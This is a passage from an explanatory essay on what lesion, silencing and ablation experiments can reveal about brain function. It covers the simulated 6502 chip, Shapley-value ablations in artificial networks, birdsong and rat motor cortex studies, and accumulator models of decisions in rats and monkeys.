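| Forced on, so the carry is always 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Removed, so the carry is always 1 | 5 | 4 |

If one game had to compute 2 + 1 before it could draw its first frame, and another had to compute 3 + 1, forcing the transistor on would stop only the second game, while removing it would stop only the first. The transistor would have the same job in both games, but an experimenter would assign it to one or the other depending on which sums the games needed and how the experimenter had damaged it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly attributes the real result to transistors carrying out generic register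 or decoding operations that one program uses and another doesn't.

Like the simulated fly brain, the simulated chip predicts the effects of damage without making the algorithm clear. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) therefore requires a description of a computation to be compact as well as faithful, which rules out a stored simulation of the whole system. The account in terms of fetching, decoding and adding is compact because it mostly ignores individual transistors. It also specifies how each module's output depends on its input, which an engineer could use to build a replacement.

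Jonas and Kording also tried several methods based on recording, with little more success. They found transistors whose switching rate varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they knew these had no direct connection with brightness. Another analysis correctly picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but knowing about those signals doesn't tell us much about how the chip processes information.

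### Isolating one operation

However, Jonas and Kording think they could have learned more from the lesions if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as the same piece of arithmetic at every step, or if they had controlled exactly which code it was running.

The adder example supports them. If an experimenter forced the carry transistor on and ran only additions, using many pairs of numbers, the answer would be too small by 2 whenever both numbers were odd. That pattern suggests a missing carry from the lowest bit, which is close to the transistor's real job and a much more useful description than "necessary for Donkey Kong".

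But the experimenter has to know already that the chip adds, and would struggle to interpret the errors without thinking of binary numbers. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip has them. They also think it is extremely difficult or even impossible to find a behaviour that needs only one aspect of the brain. So isolating an operation makes lesions more informative mainly for people who already have a good idea of what the operations are.

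Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests working up from small circuits instead. An experimenter could apply chosen inputs to a few transistors, observe the outputs and identify the logic gates, then do the same for larger circuits such as adders. With the wiring diagram, this might eventually give an account that would satisfy an engineer. The approach seems promising for a chip, but as Benster says, going beyond single neurons in a brain is much harder, because we don't know what the modules are or whether the brain has that sort of hierarchy.

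### Is the comparison fair?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience loved it and others told him he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain has far more redundancy than a chip and no separate software. Its circuits change as it learns, and evolution has made the brain highly specialised.

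A damaged chip tends either to run a program or to crash, whereas brain lesions often change behaviour more subtly. Benster describes an experiment on young zebrafish in which researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons whose activity tracked swimming. The effects varied widely, and destroying one area that researchers had thought important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

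Jonas and Kording accept many of these differences, and say that specialisation in a large mammal's brain far exceeds anything in the processor. Some brain regions that are necessary for only one behaviour may well be specialised for it, and the chip can't rule that out. It does show that selective necessity isn't enough to establish specialisation, even with perfectly targeted damage and no noise, so neuroscientists need other evidence. The redundancy that Sejnowski mentions only makes lesions harder to interpret, as with the two auditory areas that researchers had to cool together.

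A blog post with the same title, SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), objects to the choice of games. It argues that testing a damaged chip on Donkey Kong is like testing a person with brain damage on Donkey Kong, and that it would be more relevant to test the person's general mental abilities or the chip's general computing functions.

This objection is right about the chip, and Jonas and Kording make a similar point about isolating an operation. But we can pick better tests for the 6502 only because we know its basic functions. Neuroscientists usually have to start from whole behaviours, such as attacking an intruder or navigating a maze, which may be as remote from the brain's own operations as Donkey Kong is from binary addition.

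The straw-man objection is partly right too. Careful researchers do not infer a part's function from lesions alone, and Jonas and Kording say that they were testing the "naïve use" of each method. They did not test what someone with a good theory could learn by combining methods. But some researchers do make this mistake. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Science News that the paper expressed something most thoughtful people believed but hadn't said out loud. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, later complained that neuroscientists describe their work as if it shows how neurons link a stimulus to behaviour, although most of their tools are unsuited to this.

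### Ablating units in combination

Researchers can try to fix the weakness of breaking only one part at a time by also breaking parts in combination. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single and combined ablations in a small network that plays Space Invaders. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm designed its wiring. It plays poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human, but well enough for researchers to measure how much damage an ablation does.

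Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other single connection. Yet ablating that neuron along with all 11 of its connections, including the one to itself, did almost no harm.

This neuron stood for the action "do nothing". An input from another neuron pushes it towards switching on, and the loop suppresses it. If the loop is missing, the network often selects "do nothing" over the other actions, so the player stands still and scores badly. If the input is missing too, the network plays normally again. The loop is therefore necessary only while the input is there. Neuroscientists have seen something similar in cats and humans, called the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion partly or fully reverses the deficit from the first.

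To summarise the effects of many combined ablations, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group earns fairly among its members. Imagine starting with every unit ablated and restoring the units one by one. Each time, we record how much the score changes when a given unit comes back. The unit's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

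φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of units, and the sum runs over all n! orders. S is the set of units restored before unit i, and v(S) is the network's score when only the units in S are working. When the score with nothing working is zero, the units' values add up to the score of the intact network. A unit that lowers the score on average gets a negative value.

An example with two units shows why this helps. In one network, units A and B are backups for each other, so the network scores the full 100 points with either one alone. In another, the network scores zero unless both units work.

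| | Backups | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither unit | 0 | 0 |
| Score with A alone | 100 | 0 |
| Score with B alone | 100 | 0 |
| Score with both | 100 | 100 |
| Loss from ablating A alone | 0 | 100 |
| A's gain if restored first | 100 | 0 |
| A's gain if restored second | 0 | 100 |
| A's Shapley value | 50 | 50 |

Ablating the backups one at a time would suggest that neither contributes anything. The Shapley value corrects this by giving each half the credit. Ablating the partners one at a time would attribute the full 100 points to each, 200 in all, and the Shapley value corrects this by giving each 50.

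But the values are the same in both networks, so they can't be used to distinguish backups from partners. To do that, Fakhar and Hilgetag took the contribution of the pair as a whole and subtracted what each unit contributes while the other is ablated. For the backups this is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, and for the partners it is 100 − 0 − 0 = 100. The result is negative when the units overlap and positive when they achieve more together than separately. In the Space Invaders network, the loop and the input it counteracts had the strongest positive interaction of any two connections.

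With combined ablations, the "do nothing" neuron ranked first among the neurons, although it had seemed unimportant when Fakhar and Hilgetag ablated it alone. The connection that activates it got a large negative value, even though cutting only that connection had made little difference.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. Even 19 neurons can be on or off in 524,288 ways, and 51 connections in more than two quadrillion. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, giving about 70,000 different combinations. They think exhaustive combined lesions are not yet feasible in living brains, and suggest using artificial networks to predict which parts are worth disturbing. Ramaswamy, in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, proved that the fullest kinds of understanding generally require a number of experiments that grows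 exponentially with the number of neurons, unless a widely accepted conjecture is false. Sampling requires fewer experiments because it only estimates an average, but it can miss rare combinations that matter.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts. The analysis took almost nine days on one graphics processor. One expert in the first layer contributed heavily to arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities, while deeper experts tended to be more specialised. Dixit and colleagues say that the method shows what each unit does but not how it does it. Even the first claim is slightly too strong, because an expert with a high value for arithmetic could be carrying digits, copying the numbers or recognising that the question is about arithmetic.

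### What a share leaves out

Fakhar and Hilgetag state explicitly that the Shapley value measures how much a unit contributes and does not reveal its computation. They understood the frozen player only after they checked which action the neuron stood for, traced its connections and recorded its activity while the loop was cut. The Shapley values helped them choose which few parts to examine.

Recording a unit's activity doesn't reliably show how much the unit contributes to the output. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to continue an irregular signal and computed each unit's contribution at every moment. One unit contributed a great deal to the output even though it was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007. Later steps in the network can greatly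 amplify a faint signal or reduce a strong one.

Combined ablations can't distinguish exclusive-or circuits A and D from the beginning by how many inputs they get right. Circuit A has an OR unit and an AND unit, and circuit D has an OR unit and an EQUAL unit. Each circuit scores one point for each of the four inputs it gets right. With both hidden units silenced, each circuit always outputs 0 and scores 2. Restoring OR adds 1 point if it comes back first and 2 if it comes back second, so its Shapley value, the average, is 1.5. Restoring the other unit, whether AND or EQUAL, adds nothing if it comes back first and 1 point if it comes back second, so its value is 0.5.

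More silencing experiments wouldn't distinguish A from D. An experimenter can silence neither hidden unit, either one, or both, and in all four cases A and D give the same output on every input. Yet OR is instructive in A and only permissive in D, a difference that appears only when the experimenter holds OR on.

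## Birdsong and lever pressing: temporary and permanent loss compared

A brain readjusts after it loses a part, so silencing an area for an hour and removing it permanently can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the animal needs it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found this conflict in both rats and songbirds. They argued that brief silencing had exaggerated the normal role of the silenced areas.

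### A skill that survives a lesion

Bence Ölveczky's group at Harvard trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) found that rats that lost the relevant part of the motor cortex before training never learned the sequence, but rats that lost it after training performed as well as before. The second result contradicted Ölveczky's earlier assumption, shared by nearly all other scientists, that learned movements of this kind originate in the motor cortex (Harvard Gazette, *Creatures of habit*, 2015).

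The group discovered the conflict with temporary silencing by chance, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. They had been injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, into the motor cortex of trained rats, which left the rats unable to do the task. When Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's cortex during an injection, he decided to destroy the area with a toxin and compare the effects. Ten days later, the rat could still press the lever correctly, although it had not done the task since the damage.

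Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into five rats, on the side of the brain opposite each rat's preferred paw. They estimated that the drug reached a much smaller volume of tissue than the lesions had removed. Even so, the rats succeeded far less often than after saline, and their paw movements lost their usual form. Two rats that received larger injections made only a few single presses and earned no rewards.

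In another five rats, the researchers activated motor cortex neurons with a one-second pulse of light that began at the first press. This also disrupted the sequence, although the light was too weak to make a resting rat move. Even a 50-millisecond flash, tested in three of these rats, made performance worse.

### How losing background input can spoil a song

The researchers turned to zebra finches, whose circuits they knew better, to find out why the two methods disagreed. An adult male zebra finch sings one learned song with very little variation. A brain area called HVC is essential for the song, and researchers think HVC's internal activity sets its timing. HVC receives excitatory input from a smaller area, Nif.

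Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much as before. In five other birds, they silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the unstructured babbling of young birds. Muscimol injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC probably didn't cause the breakdown.

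An earlier attempt to silence Nif in adult birds found no obvious effect on song. Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative because it is uncertain how much of the drug the birds received.

Surgery usually stops a bird singing for a day or two, which could hide a short-lived deficit. The researchers therefore implanted electrodes and destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while the bird was awake, recording from HVC throughout. They tried this in 11 birds and analysed the four in which they had destroyed more than 80% of Nif.

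HVC's resting activity immediately dropped sharply, then recovered about two-thirds of the loss in 3.4 hours. The birds resumed singing after about an hour, and some of their first attempts were badly degraded. By the second day, the song had returned to its original form. By the third, HVC's activity during song differed from the original pattern by no more than the usual drift in such recordings. Across all 11 birds, HVC's activity changed more in birds where the current had destroyed more of Nif.

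The researchers then modeled how this could happen, representing HVC as a chain of 80 groups of neurons in which each group excites the next. The chain sets the order of firing, but Nif's input helps each neuron reach the voltage at which it fires. On average, that input contributes only about one of the ten millivolts between rest and firing. When it is suddenly removed, many neurons don't reach the firing voltage, so activity travels along the chain more slowly and often stops before the end.

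The model recovers through homeostatic regulation, a simple rule by which each neuron adjusts itself to keep its activity within a normal range. A neuron that stays silent during a simulated song lowers its firing threshold by a thousandth of a millivolt, and one that fires too much raises its threshold. The rule uses no information about how the song should sound, yet over thousands of simulated songs the chain starts running to the end again.

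As the model predicted, birds broke off their songs early and sang more slowly after the one-sided lesions. Both effects wore off. In the birds that had lost Nif on both sides, the song was still slightly slow a week later, so either the readjustment was incomplete or Nif normally contributes slightly to tempo. Otchy and colleagues say they can't exclude other mechanisms.

The exclusive-or circuits A and D show what this kind of readjustment can repair. Suppose the output unit in each circuit adds 1 when OR is on, subtracts 1 when the other hidden unit (AND in A, EQUAL in D) is on, and turns on if the total is above 0.5. With OR silenced, the total is never above 0, so the output unit stays off. If its threshold then drops to −0.5, it starts firing again.

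| Circuit | Output on 00, 01, 10, 11 with OR working | Just after silencing OR | After the threshold falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Circuit D recovers completely because OR was permissive there, and a lower threshold makes up for the missing drive. Circuit A still gets 00 wrong because its output unit needs OR to tell 00 apart from 01 and 10, and no threshold can replace that information. A full recovery would therefore show that the lost part had been permissive if brains could only adjust thresholds, but they can also change in other ways.

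### Did the brain compensate instead?

The rival explanation is that the area normally contributed to the behavior, and something else took over after the lesion. Neuroscientists have long worried about this. Sullivan (2016) points out in *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress* that it is widely accepted that an animal with a lesion differs from a normal animal in more than the missing area.

Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, for example, makes the eyes jump, and both areas connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a review of temporary and permanent lesions, reports that an animal recovers if it permanently loses only one of these areas, but has lasting deficits if it loses both.

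The main argument against compensation in Ölveczky's experiments is that the animals had no chance to practise. According to Scientific American, the brain can't simply switch to a different circuit without practice. The rats also regained their own peculiar movements, whereas rats that had relearned the task might well have found a new way to do it.

This argument has two weaknesses. A backup that already works, as in the eye-movement case, might need no practice. And later work on zebra finches showed that a brain can repair much of a skill without practice, even when the damage is to the area thought to generate it. Wang, Torok and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised restoration of a complex learned behavior after large-scale neuronal perturbation*, used a genetic method to disable most of the excitatory neurons in that area, HVC. The songs deteriorated severely, then recovered fully within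 two weeks. They improved substantially even in birds prevented from singing.

The remaining HVC neurons had received stronger excitatory input in the meantime, and a model based on homeostatic rules reproduced the recovery. So homeostasis, which Otchy and colleagues invoked to explain why a bird can sing without Nif, may also explain how a bird recovers its song after losing much of HVC. Recovery without practice therefore can't show that the lost neurons were merely permissive. Carlos Lois says in Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* that the original song must be stored somewhere in the brain for the birds to restore it, but that no one really knows how they access it.

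The case for Nif being permissive is still fairly good. The five birds with lesions on both sides had lost all of Nif, so whatever they needed to sing their old songs must have existed elsewhere. HVC's activity also returned to its old pattern, as one would expect if HVC had stored the sequence all along. This doesn't always happen when song recovers. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds that eventually sang normally again after researchers permanently blocked inhibitory neurons in HVC, even though HVC activity was still abnormal. But the Nif lesions can't rule out that Nif had supplied information that HVC also had.

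### Silencing, recovery and silencing again

Quintana and colleagues designed their mouse vision experiment to separate these explanations. After the mice had recovered and spent six days with V1 silenced for whole sessions, the researchers went back to silencing it on only a third of trials.

Brief silencing then brought the deficit back, and the effect was already clear in the first session that included it. Brief silencing should have had little effect if the mice had recovered because a downstream area had learned to work without V1's background input. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive, and that mice use it by default but can switch to another route when it is unavailable.

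They also considered that the downstream area might have readjusted and then changed back while V1 was working normally between sessions. In that case, the mice should have started each full session of silencing badly and improved during it. But their hit rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one. This check might miss a readjustment that took only a few minutes, but if readjustment were that fast, it would be unclear why the mice had not fully recovered in their first half-session of continuous silencing.

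That is good evidence for compensation in this task, but not in birdsong. Using the same method on Nif would clearly test Otchy and colleagues' account. If it is right, a brief second silencing should have little effect on the song once HVC has adjusted to a long one, provided that it comes before HVC adjusts back.

Quintana and colleagues describe other studies that complicate the comparison. Mice recovered a whisker-based skill about two days after losing the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, but only if they had experience with the task. Mice with auditory cortex lesions could distinguish tones again within hours, while mice whose auditory cortex was continuously silenced with optogenetics for a similar time could not. Lesions may therefore trigger some kinds of compensation that silencing doesn't.

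Compensation can sometimes begin even during brief silencing. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers inhibited hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where mice received cocaine. Other, previously quiet cells immediately became active and formed an alternative map of the place. The mice then lost their preference for the place.

### What the motor cortex does for a trained animal

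The finding that trained rats can do without motor cortex remains controversial. Neuroscience News' *Sensorimotor Cortex Commands the Performance of Skilled Movement* reports a 2016 study in which switching off the motor cortex made mice pause in the middle of a trained task, then resume when cortical activity returned. The researchers took this as evidence that the cortex is critical for carrying out the skill. It may be, but mice could also pause and resume this way if a deeper circuit produced the skill and briefly lost background input from the cortex.

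Training also affects whether silencing disrupts a movement. Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues, in *Disengagement of motor cortex from movement control during long-term learning*, trained mice on a forelimb task for months. Silencing the motor cortex impaired the movements in the early and middle stages but not in the late stage. The area had stopped being necessary without any lesion, and its sudden loss no longer disrupted whatever circuits had taken over. Otchy and colleagues' rats had also reached their best performance, yet brief silencing still impaired it. The difference could be due to the species, the task or the amount of training.

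The result also doesn't generalise to every kind of movement. The lever task deliberately required no dexterity. *A robust role for motor cortex* notes that monkeys with motor cortex lesions regain the ability to walk and climb but have lasting trouble controlling individual fingers, and that people with such lesions often have permanent weakness or paralysis.

Later work on the lever task suggests that the motor cortex may guide changes in deeper circuits during learning, and that these circuits later run the skill without it. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, rats with lesions of the dorsolateral striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, failed to master the task even after 30,000 trials. Learning also required the motor cortex neurons that project to this structure. Calling the motor cortex simply necessary or unnecessary for lever pressing leaves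 out this possible role in learning.

### Necessary at what time?

Nif is necessary for song 20 minutes after a muscimol injection but not two days after a lesion. Both results are correct, because HVC was in a different state each time. A claim of necessity should therefore include how long the brain area had been silent and how the rest of the network could have changed in that time.

The songbird case also shows that a brain area can appear necessary in a silencing experiment without performing the computation. Examining the errors closely would not necessarily have revealed this, because with Nif silenced, the birds' syllables had much the same range of durations as those of birds that had lost HVC. An experimenter who knew nothing about HVC could have described the deficit accurately and still attributed HVC's function to Nif.

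Ölveczky told Scientific American that methods such as optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function, but not necessarily that it normally does. In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) still consider these methods important for informing mechanistic models and explaining what distinct parts of a circuit do. They warn that the results are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network, and recommend weighing the assumptions, strengths and limits of each approach.

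Sullivan similarly recommends comparing new methods with older ones whose errors scientists understand better, and studying the circuits around the silenced area. In the finches, Otchy and colleagues could do both. They knew which area Nif sends signals to, recorded from it while the song failed and recovered, and had a model that predicted how the songs would go wrong. In the rats, where researchers had not yet worked out which circuits control the learned skill, they could show that silencing and lesions had different effects but could only infer why.

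## Silencing cortex during decisions based on accumulating evidence

Simple perceptual decisions are a better test of what silencing can explain than birdsong or lever pressing, because researchers already have a mathematical model of how animals make them. Each parameter in the model has a definite meaning, so researchers can silence a brain area, fit the model to the animal's choices and see which parameters change. Those changes could support a claim about what the area does, in addition to showing that it is necessary.

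### The accumulator model

Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, applied the model to 14 rats that had learned to compare two streams of clicks. A rat holds its nose in a central port for two seconds. During that time, a speaker on each side plays clicks at random moments for 0.1 to 1 second, at a combined rate of about 40 per second. When a light goes out, the rat can earn a reward by poking its nose into the port on the side that played more clicks.

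A perfect counter would keep a running total of right clicks minus left clicks. In the model, this total is the decision variable, a. Leaving out some details, it changes as follows:

da = λa dt + (right clicks − left clicks) + σ dW

Here da is the change in a over a very short time dt. Each right click raises a by about 1, and each left click lowers it by about 1. The last term adds random noise, and σ sets its size.

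The first term describes the rat's memory. If λ is zero, a keeps its value between clicks. If λ is negative, a leaks back towards zero, so the rat gradually forgets the early clicks. If λ is positive, a grows away from zero, so the early clicks count for more than the late ones. The time constant of the leak or growth is 1/λ.

When the clicks stop, the model chooses right if a is above a boundary near zero, and left otherwise. If a reaches a bound of +B or −B before then, it stays there and later clicks have no effect. On a small fraction of trials, called lapses, the choice is random. The full model has nine parameters, including some for extra sources of noise and two for how one click alters the impact of the next.

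Silencing could in principle change any of these, and each change would leave a different pattern in the choices.

| Change in the model | Pattern of choices |
|---|---|
| More leak | Early clicks stop counting, so long trials suffer more than short ones |
| More instability, or a lower bound | Late clicks count for less |
| More noise | Extra errors come mainly when the two counts are close |
| More lapses | Errors rise on easy trials as well as hard ones |
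| A constant added to a | Choices favour one side, mainly when the counts are close |
| Weaker clicks on one side | Choices favour the other side, but a large enough majority of the weaker clicks can still win |
| Random reversals of finished decisions for one side | Choices favour the other side, however easy the trial |

Leak and lapses both lower accuracy, so distinguishing them requires the timing of the clicks. Suppose three right clicks come 0.6 seconds before the end and two left clicks come at the very end. Without leak or noise, *a* finishes at 3 − 2 = 1, and the choice is right. If λ is −4 per second, each early click shrinks to e^(−2.4), or about 0.09, by the end, so *a* finishes at about 0.27 − 2 = −1.73, and the choice is left. A leaky rat will make this mistake fairly reliably but will do well if the same right clicks come last, whereas a rat that lapses will guess regardless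 of the order.

### An area that tracks the decision

Most of the recordings behind the accumulator model come from monkeys. A monkey watches a patch of moving elements, judges whether the overall motion is to the left or right, and answers by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the motion itself, so they could supply the evidence in the equation. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise or lower their firing as the monkey watches, and do so more steeply when the motion is stronger, as the variable a should.

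Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, confirmed both patterns in two monkeys. They also measured choice probability, which is how well a neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice across repeats of the same stimulus, where 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so anyone choosing an area to silence based on these correlations would have picked LIP.

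Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol into one area or the other and used nearby electrodes to check that the neurons were silenced. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by an average of 68.5% across six sessions. In three of these sessions, they also moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, and performance returned to normal, so drowsiness or poor motivation is unlikely to explain the drop in sensitivity.

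In 21 LIP sessions, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys showed no bias towards either target. But in a simpler task, where they could look at either of two remembered targets, the drug made them choose the one opposite the silenced hemisphere about 9% less often.

The motion came in seven short pulses, so Katz and colleagues could also estimate how much each pulse influenced the choice. This matters because a leakier accumulator might still be just as accurate overall. Silencing LIP did not shift the monkeys' reliance towards early or late pulses. Silencing MT reduced the influence of all seven pulses roughly evenly, as expected if the evidence itself had become weaker or noisier, whereas a leak would have spared the last pulses.

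The MT result is therefore evidence about MT's role, although researchers already had good reason to think that the area encodes motion. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals may come from feedback or emerge from extensive training. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) addresses a similar problem in visual areas. The researchers measured choice-related signals in four monkeys before and after silencing nearby neurons in MT or in V4, which they paired with a shape task. They aimed to separate the part of the signal that contributes to the decision from the part that doesn't.

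### A deficit that wore off

Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other areas had compensated for LIP, both within sessions and from one session to the next, and found none. They had silenced LIP in only one hemisphere, so in six more sessions they put both targets on the side of space that the silenced LIP represents, to make the other hemisphere less useful. Performance still didn't clearly change.

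Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys and found a deficit. Two monkeys judged motion. The other two saw a target appear on each side and had to look at whichever appeared first. The researchers first located LIP neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, then tried to silence as many of them as possible. They used muscimol in three monkeys and chemogenetics in the fourth.

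In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four monkeys chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions that began with a clear bias, they chose correctly on about 60% of trials when that target was the right answer and on 80–100% when the other target was. This gap shrank over the next few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from session to session.

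The electrodes showed that LIP was still silent, so the drug had not worn off. At the end of their sessions, two of the monkeys also chose between pieces of fruit held on either side of the mouth, and they still strongly preferred the piece on the same side as the silenced hemisphere. They had learned to make up for the loss in the decision task, but not in general.

Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues missed this effect because the earlier injections left many of the relevant neurons working, since their own covered about 1.5 times as much cortex. Katz and colleagues had used 7.4 microlitres of muscimol on average. When Jeurissen and colleagues injected 8 microlitres at a similar concentration, instead of their usual 20, they also saw no effect, but they did this in only one session, in a monkey whose bias was already shrinking. They also suggest that the conspicuous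 moving elements in the earlier experiment may have discouraged the monkeys from adding up evidence over time, in which case there would be little reason to expect LIP to matter.

Monkeys in the LIP experiment could perform normally with a good part of LIP silenced in one hemisphere, so they did not need the missing activity to do the task. But they may still have used it when it was available, as the mice in the vision experiment did with V1. As Jeurissen and colleagues put it, "causation does not imply necessity". A negative result like this is more informative if the researchers silence nearly all the relevant neurons and examine the first trials separately, before the animal has had much chance to adapt.

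The positive result also has more than one explanation. The main effect was a bias, which Jeurissen and colleagues compare to the effect of making one answer less likely or less valuable. Adding a constant to *a* would produce much the same bias. Effects on sensitivity were inconsistent across the monkeys, but the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both answers, so sensitivity might survive even if LIP normally accumulates the evidence. The experiment shows that LIP influences these decisions, but not whether it accumulates the evidence or makes one side of space matter more.

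### Fitting the model to a silenced rat

In rats, the posterior parietal cortex and the frontal orienting fields (FOF) both show ramping activity like that in monkey LIP. Researchers often compare the rat posterior parietal cortex with the area around LIP, and the FOF help to plan turning movements. Erlich and colleagues silenced both cortical areas with muscimol, in 161 infusions.

The parietal results resembled those of Katz and colleagues. Silencing the area on both sides lowered accuracy by 3.6%, an effect that was not significant in any individual rat. Silencing it on one side produced no reliable bias, even at very high doses. Yet on trials where either port earned a reward, the same treatment shifted the rats' choices by 26 percentage points towards the silenced side. (Some of that shift may have come from the drug spreading into visual areas next door.)

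Erlich and colleagues found one condition in which the parietal cortex also mattered for the click task. When they silenced the FOF on both sides, silencing the parietal cortex on one side biased choices by about 15%. They suggest that the parietal cortex sends a weak signal about which side to choose, which a stronger signal from the FOF normally overrides.

Silencing the FOF on both sides, at half the dose, lowered accuracy by 10.3%. The rats had no trouble on interleaved trials where they only had to go to a lit port, so they could still move normally. By the usual standard, the FOF is necessary for accumulating evidence and the parietal cortex matters little, if at all.

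The researchers then fitted the model to 1,809 trials with the FOF silenced on both sides. Either more leak or more lapses could reproduce the graph of choices against the difference in clicks, but lapses alone fit the choices very badly once the model used the timing of each click. The best fit changed λ from about +1.2 to −4.1 per second, so the rats behaved as if they remembered only about the last quarter of a second. Two simpler analyses supported this. Silencing hardly affected the shortest trials, and late clicks influenced the choice more than early ones.

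The size of the leak is much less certain than its presence. When Erlich and colleagues let only λ change, the best-fitting value was −12.4, which corresponds to a memory of about 0.08 seconds. This simpler model was better than the full one by one standard score that penalises extra parameters, but worse by another. In the full model, the researchers couldn't separate changes in noise from changes in lapses, because each could partly substitute for the other.

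A leak in the fitted model doesn't show that the FOF stores the running total. If it does, silencing it would damage the store directly. But the total might be stored elsewhere, with the FOF only passing the result on to the movement system. Silencing the FOF might then force the rat to rely on another route that can only use recent clicks, and its choices would look just as leaky. Erlich and colleagues describe both possibilities and say they can't tell from this fit which is correct.

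### Why the frontal area seems to act late

The stronger evidence came from silencing the FOF on one side. Rats became 52 percentage points more accurate when the correct port was on the silenced side than when it was on the other side. Even when nearly all the clicks came from the side opposite the silenced one, they did no better than chance.

Erlich and colleagues compared four explanations by changing one number for each in a model already fitted to the rats' normal behaviour. The log likelihood measures how probable the 3,836 observed choices are under each explanation, and values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

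| Single change | Log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Reversals of finished decisions for the opposite side | −1963.1 |
| Different weight for clicks on the opposite side | −2013.1 |
| A constant added to a | −2217.4 |
| Different noise for clicks on the opposite side | −2272.7 |

The difference of 50 between the first two models means the choices are about 10^21 times as probable under the first. In that model, the rat decides to go to the opposite side as often as usual, but then reverses 52% of those decisions, whether the trials were easy or hard. The model that adds a constant to *a* fits badly because a large majority of clicks should overcome the constant.

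None of the other single changes fitted as well. A model with eight free parameters reached −1957.5, but that gain was too small to justify seven more parameters. The first explanation also did best when Erlich and colleagues repeatedly left out one session, fitted the models to the rest and tested them on the missing one. They then ran trials that were about as easy as the task can be, with a fast stream of clicks from one side only. The bias was much the same, as expected if the bias arises after the rat has decided.

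Judging by the model, the FOF seems to be needed at a late stage of the computation, after the brain has converted the running total into a choice of left or right, or perhaps during that conversion. Erlich and colleagues acknowledge that silencing one side might have created an imbalance large enough to hide a subtler role in accumulation. But they had other reasons for placing the FOF late. Recordings suggested that its activity mostly represents which port the rat would choose if the signal to go came now. In related experiments, they used light to silence one side of the FOF briefly, and found no effect if they did so while the clicks were playing, well before the signal to go.

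That timing result is important because it doesn't depend on which parameters the model includes. If the FOF held the running total, a brief interruption in the middle of the clicks should have damaged that total, unless another area could restore it.

### A memory with two resting points

The accumulator model describes the bias as a reversal of finished decisions but includes no mechanism for the reversal. Piet and colleagues (2017), in *Rat prefrontal cortex inactivations during decision making*, looked for a mechanism in a two-node attractor network, a network whose activity settles into one of a few stable patterns. Depending on its configuration, such a network can add up evidence, sort it into two categories or remember a choice already made.

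A one-variable equation, much simpler than their network, shows how a memory of this kind works:

dx/dt = x − x³

The variable x settles at +1 or −1, which could stand for "go right" and "go left". It goes to +1 if it starts above zero and to −1 if it starts below. Whether x starts at 0.1 or 0.8, it ends up at +1, so once x has settled, the network holds no information about how strong the evidence was.

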